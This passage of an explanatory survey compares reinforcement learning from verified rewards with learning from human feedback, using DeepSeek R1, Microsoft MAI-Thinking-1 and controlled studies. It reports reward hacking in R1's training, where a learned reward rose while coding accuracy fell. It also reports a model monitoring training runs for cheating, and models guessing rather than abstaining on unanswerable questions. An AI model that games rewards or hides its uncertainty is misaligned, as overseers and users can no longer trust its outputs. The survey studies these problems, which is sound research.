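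Invalid problems can do more damage. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the outputs of programs it had written. Their normal setup, like AZR's, admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% with this filter but fell to 0.2% without it, even though the executor still checked every answer. Without the filter, the proposer had filled the training set with programs whose outputs were ambiguous, such as ones that depend on the order in which Python stores items.

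Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than improving the reward, but their own reward may have contributed to the collapse. Their proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a program that the solver never predicts correctly receives the maximum, whereas AZR's formula gives it zero. Their second experiment used a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one integer output. In that language, removing the filter did not cause a collapse as long as the executor checked the answers, but accuracy stayed near its starting level.

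Even with the filter, learning eventually stopped. In one run, the model improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly while it practiced on stored problems, and stagnated after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of new proposals were eligible for the training set. According to Pu and colleagues, the main obstacle had shifted from validity to finding problems of suitable difficulty for the solver. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which would bring back some of the human input the method was meant to remove.

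### The evidence in late 2026

Replacing human solutions with the model's own has worked well on tasks with a reliable check, and RLVR now does this routinely. There is less evidence for replacing human problems. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes stagnation in self-play to a lack of new information that the model can learn, not to poorly designed rewards. This explanation fits the late stage of Pu and colleagues' experiment, although reward design clearly affects what the proposer writes.

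*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, calls stability the central issue and describes collapse as the default outcome when the filter on problems fails or rewards lose their connection to reality. It bases this on a study with the same conclusions as Pu and colleagues', so it is not independent confirmation. The survey also notes that conversations between language models tend to drift toward the same few patterns whatever the starting topic. A proposer that writes problems for thousands of rounds may become repetitive in a similar way.

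The AZR results suggest that larger models benefit more from this training, and Bailey and colleagues expect a larger proposer to write better problems. But Bailey and colleagues tested only one model size, and AZR's largest model had 14 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether larger models gained more because they wrote better problems or because they were more capable to begin with, since Zhao and colleagues had no comparable models trained on human-supplied problems at 3 or 14 billion parameters.

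## Training reports from large models

The experiments described so far mostly used models small enough to train several times under different conditions. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to do that, but some publish detailed reports on how they trained their models. These reports are the main evidence of how much verified rewards can achieve at scale and which kinds of human input developers kept.

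Tülu 3, the late-2024 model whose report introduced the term RLVR, was trained with verified rewards in a final stage after SFT and preference training. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this stage raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on following instructions with checkable constraints. The preference stage before it had raised MATH accuracy by more than 10 points. Two months later, DeepSeek released a model whose post-training used only verified rewards.

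### R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and skipped SFT. They used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering and to put each part between its own tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. A program checked correctness by comparing final answers with reference answers or by running code against tests.

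Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such rewards in large training runs. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have required more computing and complicated the process.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the 16 answers to each question with one another. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most frequent of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Human participants averaged 37.8%, according to the paper's supplement.

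The gains were largest on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward had no term for length. Guo and colleagues had three experts choose words that indicate reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one example, the model interrupts its own algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and rechecks the solution from the beginning.

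Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages. Longer answers contain more of most words, however, which weakens the counts as evidence. The surge in "wait" also roughly coincides with step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The word count doesn't show how often a "wait" led the model to correct a mistake.

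The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. It cost $202,000 at the rental price Guo and colleagues assume, $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 Base and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within the same chain of reasoning, and its output was hard to read. It was also weak on tasks outside its training. It did poorly on general requests and satisfied all the constraints in only 46.6% of prompts on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The reward did not penalize any of this. Mixing languages may even have helped slightly. When Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language while training a 7-billion-parameter model, its mathematics scores held steady but its coding scores fell a little.

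### The human input that returned in R1

DeepSeek-R1, which the company released alongside R1-Zero, was meant for ordinary users. Guo and colleagues returned to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. **Fine-tuning on readable reasoning.** They sampled R1-Zero on thousands of problems and kept answers that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same way, and people checked the results.
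2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable problems.** The reward now included the share of words in the target language.
3. **Fine-tuning on a broad mixture.** The stage-two model supplied about 600,000 correct reasoning samples. Another 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly reused from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's conventional chat model. For some of these tasks, a model wrote out reasoning and annotators checked it.
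4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Rules still marked the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored general requests.

The prompts for reinforcement learning were divided as follows:

| Type of prompt | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
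| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| General requests | 66,000 | Reward models |

About 80,000 prompts were thus checkable, compared with 66,000 that needed a learned reward. (The accompanying text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 prompts about safety.)

Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The mathematics problems they included went up to the level of international Olympiads, but all had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. The science questions were easy to mark, but each had only four to eight options, so a random guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the full reward.

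Human preferences shaped R1 less directly than they had shaped InstructGPT. To train the helpfulness reward model, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and they kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to keep the reward model from favoring long ones. The reward model was thus trained to predict the choices of DeepSeek-V3, which people had trained to reflect their preferences.

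DeepSeek trained a second reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. This model scored the whole response because the reasoning can also contain harmful content. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, which constrained the reasoning less. DeepSeek rated the resulting safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and better with a separate filtering system.

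Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
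| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Fine-tuning on readable reasoning raised the IFEval score by 25 points, but the resulting model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small fine-tuning set. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems then closed most of the AIME gap but hardly changed the IFEval score. This fits their view that verified rewards improve reasoning but have little effect on the qualities that users notice.

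The paper also argues that human solutions can limit a model because they often leave out reflection and checking. R1-Zero's lead over R1 on the science and olympiad benchmarks is consistent with this, but R1's much higher programming rating is not. The two models differ in too many ways for these scores to show whether the argument is right.

The gains in the last stage, which mixed verified and learned rewards, are also hard to attribute. The AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points, presumably due largely to the reward models. But the Codeforces rating also rose, by 283 points, which is more than the "marginal" improvement in code that Guo and colleagues describe.

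The scores on general requests also need some caution because GPT-4 judges the answers. On Arena-Hard, another such benchmark, R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last training stage. Guo and colleagues had used the Arena-Hard prompt format to collect the preferences that trained the reward model, so R1's training resembled the test.

### A reward that rose while coding fell

The final stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, but Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400. They found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, shown in the supplement, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. They attribute this to biases in the reward model.

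By contrast, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards, and its accuracy on mathematics kept improving. This result comes closest of the paper's evidence to supporting the argument from exploitation, that a fixed check withstands long training better than a learned reward does.

But the coding result doesn't by itself prove that the model exploited the reward, because training that concentrates on one kind of task can make a model worse at another. The helpfulness model was built for general requests, so coding accuracy might have fallen even if the reward had measured helpfulness perfectly. A more direct test would be to have people compare answers from early and late in the run. If they stopped preferring the later answers while the reward continued to rise, exploitation would be the likely cause.

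For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning only briefly. They describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

R1 changed how other developers trained their models. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), AI researcher Huan Sun calls R1 "quite influential" among researchers. By 2026, large training runs commonly started with verified rewards for mathematics and code, and developers differed mainly in how they trained models on other tasks.

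### DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026

DeepSeek abandoned the type of reward model it had used for R1. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it wrote or collected training tasks with rubrics and had the model being trained grade the answers. Reinforcement learning improves the model's answers and its grading at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this took only a "minimal" set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning when it grades.

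DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust. However, the approach relies on rewards assigned by a model, and the R1 paper warns that such rewards become easier to exploit as training continues. A grader that shares its parameters with the model it grades may also overlook that model's mistakes. On the other hand, a grader that reasons through a rubric can base its score on more information than a network that outputs a single number, and it improves along with the model it grades.

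The verified rewards in DeepSeek-V4 also reach the final model indirectly. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, for example in mathematics and programming, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then combined them through on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model (the student) writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the specialists (the teachers). The loss to be minimized is

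$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the specialist's weight. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of the previous version. An answer key gives one mark for a whole solution, whereas a teacher provides a target for every token. The student can therefore learn from a solution that no verifier has marked, but it also inherits whatever the specialists learned from flaws in their rewards.

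Moonshot, another Chinese developer, uses a similar sequence. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and highlights reinforcement learning in its post-training. Third-party research notes on *Kimi K3* list the stages as SFT, reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort, and on-policy distillation from all nine. For the earlier *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot used verifiable rewards to train tool use and also taught the model to create sub-agents and delegate work to them.

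### Microsoft's recipe

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), one of the most detailed accounts from that year, describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any token. Microsoft trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning: one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers and finished with another short round of reinforcement learning. The final model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks.

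Rewards for mathematics come from comparing answers with a reference, using a program or, in some cases, an AI judge. Rewards for code come from tests. For tool-use tasks, a program can check whether a database ended up in the right state, and AI judges also assess whether the model understood the task and how well it performed. For other tasks, Microsoft used trained reward models.

| Model | Rules, tests and answer matching | Separate reward model | Rubric or AI judge |
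|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | All rewards | None | None |
| R1 | Mathematics, code, science, logic | Helpfulness and safety | Some answers selected for fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are easy to verify | None | Tasks that are hard to verify |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Many answers, code tests, database states | Some tasks | Some answers, quality of work with tools |

Even on a mathematics problem, correctness is only part of the reward. Microsoft adds a bonus for reasoning in English and subtracts a penalty for length:

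$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{lang}}R_{\text{lang}} - w_{\text{len}}\,\rho\,\frac{|y|}{\ell_{\max}}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $\ell_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $\rho$ is the share of the model's answers to the problem that succeed. With Microsoft's weight of $w_{\text{len}}=0.25$, an answer of half the maximum length loses 0.1 if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 if it solves it 10% of the time. The penalty thus encourages short answers to easy problems but leaves room for longer reasoning on hard ones. Microsoft removed the penalty in the final phase, when it allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens.

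To find problems of suitable difficulty, Microsoft first samples 16 answers to each problem. If between one and 12 are correct, it continues to 128 answers, eight times as many per problem as R1-Zero used. It then trains on the problem only if 10% to 80% of those answers are correct. The first check discards some hard problems by chance. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 answers are wrong.

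Long runs sometimes collapsed, especially early in the project. To recover, Microsoft fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on about a million answers from the failed run, then resumed reinforcement learning. In experiments on this step, including answers with wrong final results worked about as well as using only correct ones. This is surprising because filtering out wrong answers was central to early self-training methods. Even the failed attempts probably contained useful reasoning, because verified rewards had already shaped the model that wrote them. Microsoft ultimately used only correct answers because it had more than enough of them.

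Microsoft dealt with mathematical proofs differently from DeepSeek. A third of the problems in its science and mathematics collection were originally proofs. Language models rewrote them as questions with checkable answers, and Microsoft dropped questions for which repeated attempts gave different answers. The rewritten questions keep the subject matter of the proofs, but the reward still depends only on the final answer. Microsoft also converted most multiple-choice questions, because guessing makes their reward unreliable.

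### Where the human work went

Much of the human work in these recipes now goes into the material that verifiers need. Microsoft collected more than 5 million science and mathematics problems from textbooks, academic papers, online forums, competition archives and paid vendors. Vendors also supplied some of its 160,000 competitive programming problems. For R1, DeepSeek took contest problems from the web. Since the original test cases were not public, it had a language model write programs to generate new ones. It then used correct and incorrect solutions that people had submitted to the contests to find out which tests could tell them apart.

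For software engineering, a verifier needs a whole environment, meaning a copy of a real project that runs, a description of the bug, and tests that detect a correct repair. Microsoft AI started from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language-model agent then built an environment for each suitable one:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
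| Pull requests collected | 102 million |
| Accepted, limited in size, with tests and a linked bug report | 4.87 million |
| Environment built successfully | 2.08 million |
| At least one test fails before the repair and passes after it | 745,452 |
| Still works in the training system | 265,617 |

Only about one pull request in 400 became a valid environment. The agent also rewrote problem descriptions, such as "fix things", that didn't make clear to the model what the tests required. This work would have been extremely slow by hand. Programmers still wrote the essential parts of the verifier, which were the repair and its tests, but they did so for their own projects and not to train AI.

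Language models are also taking over some of the quality control. When Microsoft's strongest model rarely gave the reference answer to a problem, an AI judge compared the reference answer with the model's most common answer, without labels showing which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, Microsoft discarded the problem. This removes problems with wrong reference answers, but it can also remove hard problems with correct ones if the judge and the model make the same mistake.

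People still watch for failures that automatic checks miss. At Microsoft, a language model monitors training runs for signs of cheating, and people review the cases it flags. People also decide what counts as safe. Microsoft AI corrects both harmful compliance and needless refusal in the same training loop, but someone has to decide which requests the model should refuse. Someone also has to decide what makes an answer good under a rubric, even if a model does all the grading.

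The amount of paid human work this involves is harder to determine. R1's cost table covers only computing, so it omits pay for the annotators who rewrote and checked the reasoning. The news article *Microsoft strikes out on its own* (2026) lists the full set of datasets and data providers for MAI-Thinking-1 as undisclosed. The reports therefore support the claim that the kind of human work has changed, but not that the total has fallen.

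### Missing comparisons and incomplete disclosure

A training report usually has no control group. The closest to one for R1 is DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but went through conventional post-training. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they scored 65.9% and 36.2%. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, where they scored 49.2% and 42.0%. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run.

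This pattern fits the idea that verified rewards help most where developers use them most. But R1 also had different training data and wrote much longer answers than V3, and extra reasoning may help more with contest problems than with software bugs. To isolate the effect of the reward, DeepSeek would have had to train a third model with the same base, problems and amount of computing as R1, but a different source of feedback.

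Developers also choose what to publish. Scientists from outside DeepSeek examined the R1 models before publication in Nature, which is rare for an AI company, according to *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* in Science News. Even so, some of the numbers are difficult to reconcile. The original preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, gave R1-Zero's final AIME accuracy as 71.0% instead of 77.9%. According to the Nature paper, training covered the data 1.6 times. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps would then imply about 208,000 questions, but the data table lists only about 80,000 checkable ones.

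Other developers disclose less or do so later. Moonshot had not disclosed Kimi K3's training data or methods when it launched the model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026). Such gaps matter because readers learn mostly about the recipe that worked. If a developer tried several rewards and reported only the best, that reward would look more dependable than it was.

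Benchmark questions may also have leaked into pre-training. The data for DeepSeek-V3 Base ends in July 2024, months after the 2024 AIME. Guo and colleagues removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but they acknowledge that their method cannot catch paraphrases. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of R1-Zero's performance, since the model scored 88.1% on the Chinese olympiad, held after the cutoff.

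The base model had also seen much reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues write that its web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. They credit this exposure to reasoning for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. "No human-labeled reasoning" therefore accurately describes R1-Zero's post-training, but not all of its training.

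MAI-Thinking-1 removes part of this doubt. Microsoft used no synthetic data in pre-training, tried to filter AI-generated text out of its sources, and began reinforcement learning from a model that it says had never been trained on reasoning traces. Accuracy still rose over thousands of steps. Verified rewards can evidently improve a model that hasn't first learned to copy another AI system's long reasoning. But Microsoft's model had already been trained on many examples of human reasoning in textbooks, research papers and code, and a further stage of training before reinforcement learning had emphasized mathematics and science.

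## Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually change both the prompts and the reward, because developers tend to use a verifier on mathematics problems and a reward model on chat requests. If the resulting models differ, either change could be responsible. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately and kept the rest of the training the same.

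### Separating the prompts from the reward

They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts from one of three sources or a mixture of them. The "Math" prompts were competition problems from the MATH dataset. The "Web" prompts were questions with reference answers, mostly about science and engineering, from the General-Reasoner collection. The "Chat" prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of the Chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics.

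A rule-based matcher graded answers to the Math prompts, and a small verifier model graded answers to the Web prompts. The alternative to these verifiers was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, which can score an answer to any prompt without a reference answer. Every run used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing a group of answers as GRPO does. Each run lasted 60 steps and had no drift penalty.

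| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
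| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half Math, half Chat | Verifier for Math, reward model for Chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half Math, half Chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

All scores are percentages. The AIME column averages the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer over one from an older version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for answer length.

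On MATH500, the model trained on chat requests scored within a point of the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. The chat-trained model trailed by 2.6 points on the AIME and led by 31 points on AlpacaEval.

Comparing rows with the same prompts isolates the effect of the reward. On the Math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model lowered MATH500 by 1 point and AIME by 1.8, and raised AlpacaEval by 4.4. On the Web prompts, the same change moved each mathematics score by at most 1.5 points but raised AlpacaEval by 12.7. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters for conversation mainly when the prompts allow answers to differ in more than the final result, which competition problems rarely do. More verifiable data did not help on AlpacaEval either. General-Reasoner's own 4-billion-parameter model, trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many Web questions,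 scored only 30.3.

They conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. That is too strong, because training on Math prompts with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Some of this rise may only reflect the model learning when to stop, since a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers ran into the length limit, compared with 3% after that training. The experiments also couldn't test a verifier on the Chat prompts, which have no reference answers.

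### Mixing the rewards and changing their order

In the mixed runs, using the verifier for the mathematics half gave higher scores on MATH500 and AIME than using the reward model for everything, but the AlpacaEval score was 7.5 points lower. The advantage in mathematics is doubtful because it disappeared when Yin and colleagues repeated the run that used only the reward model with a different random seed. The repeated run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. The gap on AlpacaEval remained, at 6 points.

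They also applied the two rewards one after the other:

| Order of training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with verifier, then Chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then Math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat with reward model, then Web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training with the verifier first produced the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run in the study. Compared with training on chat alone, ending with mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9 points, while ending with the Web questions lowered it by less than 1. But the order hardly affected scores on Arena-Hard, which also tests open-ended requests. The sequential runs had twice as many steps and prompts as the single runs, so the order alone can't explain the mathematics scores.

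### Does RLHF generalize better?

In the main table, RLHF seems to transfer to mathematics better than RLVR transfers to conversation. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts as an effective way to improve both. Alternatively, the base model may already have had much of the mathematical and programming skill, and almost any reasonable reward may bring it out.

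The programming scores favor this second explanation. The Math prompts contained almost no programming, yet training on them raised HumanEval by 24 points, as much as training on chat did. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at only 32.9 on HumanEval, well below the 4-billion-parameter model, and reached 85 to 90 after every type of training tried. It is hard to believe that the larger model knew less about programming, so its low starting score probably reflects how it presented its answers. In mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 17.2% of the AIME problems at least once in four attempts, which is more than any of the trained models in the table solved on average in one. And 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise MATH500 to 76.4, while AlpacaEval kept rising steeply up to 5,000. (Some experiments even find gains from random rewards.)

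Yin and colleagues reply that the gains reflect better reasoning. Only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 answers had sound reasoning but a badly formatted result, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. However, their count of reasoning errors includes answers that got stuck repeating themselves or only restated the problem, so part of the improvement could come from completing answers properly.

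On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, the chat run again matched the verifier run on MATH500, 47.2 to 46.8. But the starting model already scored 43.6, which suggests that the two rewards looked equally good partly because neither improved the model much.

The reward model also depends on human work that the figure of 5,000 prompts leaves out. It was trained on many human preferences collected before the experiment, and may have learned from them to recognize sound reasoning. The result therefore shows that a developer can reuse old labels on new prompts, which is valuable, but not that RLHF needs fewer labels than RLVR. The size of the reward model mattered less, since versions with 3 and 4 billion parameters gave similar results in mathematics and still scored about 54 on AlpacaEval.

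Models also produced the conversation scores, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the main judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the chat run still won, but its lead over the Math verifier run fell from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The chat model also wrote longer answers, typically 729 tokens on AlpacaEval versus about 440 for the verifier runs. Correcting Arena-Hard for length and formatting left a gap of 14 points, so length explains little of the gap. But judges and reward models may share preferences that people don't have, and no people compared the answers.

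The largest uncertainty is whether the results would hold in longer training. Each run generated about 61,000 answers of at most 3,072 tokens, while R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million, many of them far longer. A fixed check should have its greatest advantage in long runs, where a model has time to exploit a learned reward, but this experiment stops well before that point. The verifier's small lead on the AIME is also inconclusive, because two runs that differed only in their random seed were 1.5 points apart, and the chat run led by 2.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter model.

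### Contrary results

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) also compared rewards on the same prompts, using the same Skywork reward model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already gone through extensive post-training, on 3,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five contests. The model scored 35.2% before this training.

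| Training problems | Rule-based verifier | Reward model | Judge that reasons, no reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 39.6% | 37.3% | 41.2% |
| Hard to verify | 35.7% | 36.0% | 43.4% |

On the easy-to-verify problems, training with the verifier produced about twice the gain of training with the reward model and better results on four of the five contests. This may differ from Yin and colleagues' result because earlier post-training had already brought out the skills that any reward can bring out. Further improvement may have required a more accurate signal. The choice of reward model also mattered, since training with another one, Athene-RM-8B, lowered accuracy on the hard-to-verify problems to 29.8%.

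The verifier lost almost all of its advantage when the answers were complicated expressions that the matching program couldn't compare reliably. The best results came from a third kind of reward, a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. Aggarwal and colleagues trained this judge with verified rewards, rewarding it when its score matched a label from a larger model. The comparison is uneven because the judge had 32 billion parameters and the reward model 8 billion. But even the 1.7-billion-parameter model, judging its own answers without extra training, reached 38.8% on the hard-to-verify problems and beat every reward model they tested.

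*Where and What to Reward?* could not test a verifier on chat requests. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) comes close to such a test by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. This method beat an RLHF baseline by 1.75 and 2.30 points on average on two models already trained to reason, and by 0.50 on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. A verifier can therefore help with open-ended work, although these margins are small, and the answer key still depends on someone or something judging which option is best.

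### The two methods point by point

The experiments leave the practical differences between the methods largely intact:

| | RLHF | Verified rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per label | A person for each comparison, then little for each score | A reference answer or tests for each problem, then little for each mark |
| Noise | People disagree, partly about taste | Rule-based matchers rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics but reject some correct ones |
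| Sparsity | Every answer gets a score, so training can rank wrong answers | A group of answers that all fail gives no signal |
| Scope | Any request for which people can compare answers | Tasks with a usable check |
| Exploitability | The score can keep rising after quality stops improving | Usually harder to exploit, but tests and matchers have gaps |
| Left unrewarded | Correctness that the labelers could not recognize | Tone, honesty about uncertainty, refusal of harmful requests |

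The cost comparison depends on whether a developer already has a suitable reward model, because a developer without one must first pay for preference data. Yin and colleagues used a public reward model, and their chat run took 3.3 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 2.6 hours for Math with a verifier.

A reward model scores every answer, but the scores are useful only if they rank better answers higher. Given eight failed proofs, it may score the most confident one above the one closest to being right. A verifier gives all eight the same score and so provides no guidance about which is closest, which makes training safer but slower.

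In RLHF, people can consider politeness, safety or creativity when they compare answers, even if they do so inconsistently. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives these qualities no weight, so training may weaken any that get in the way of a correct answer.

### Guessing at unanswerable questions

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that maximizes it should never admit ignorance. "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average.

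Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training with verified rewards changes how often models say "I don't know" to problems with no answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on unanswerable ones. In one example, the model had to find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers without being told where the list began. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. On one set of unanswerable problems, the share of "I don't know" responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The share also fell for the other three models.

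Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those raised the same model's abstention rate to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 contest problems. The smallest model barely learned to abstain with 10% unanswerable problems and needed about 30%.

Abstention also carried over to factual questions with no known answer, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were about mathematics or physics, so a model that had only learned to say "I don't know" to most factual questions would have scored just as well.

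### Confidence in right and wrong answers

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the RLVR reward depends only on correctness, so a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

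$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

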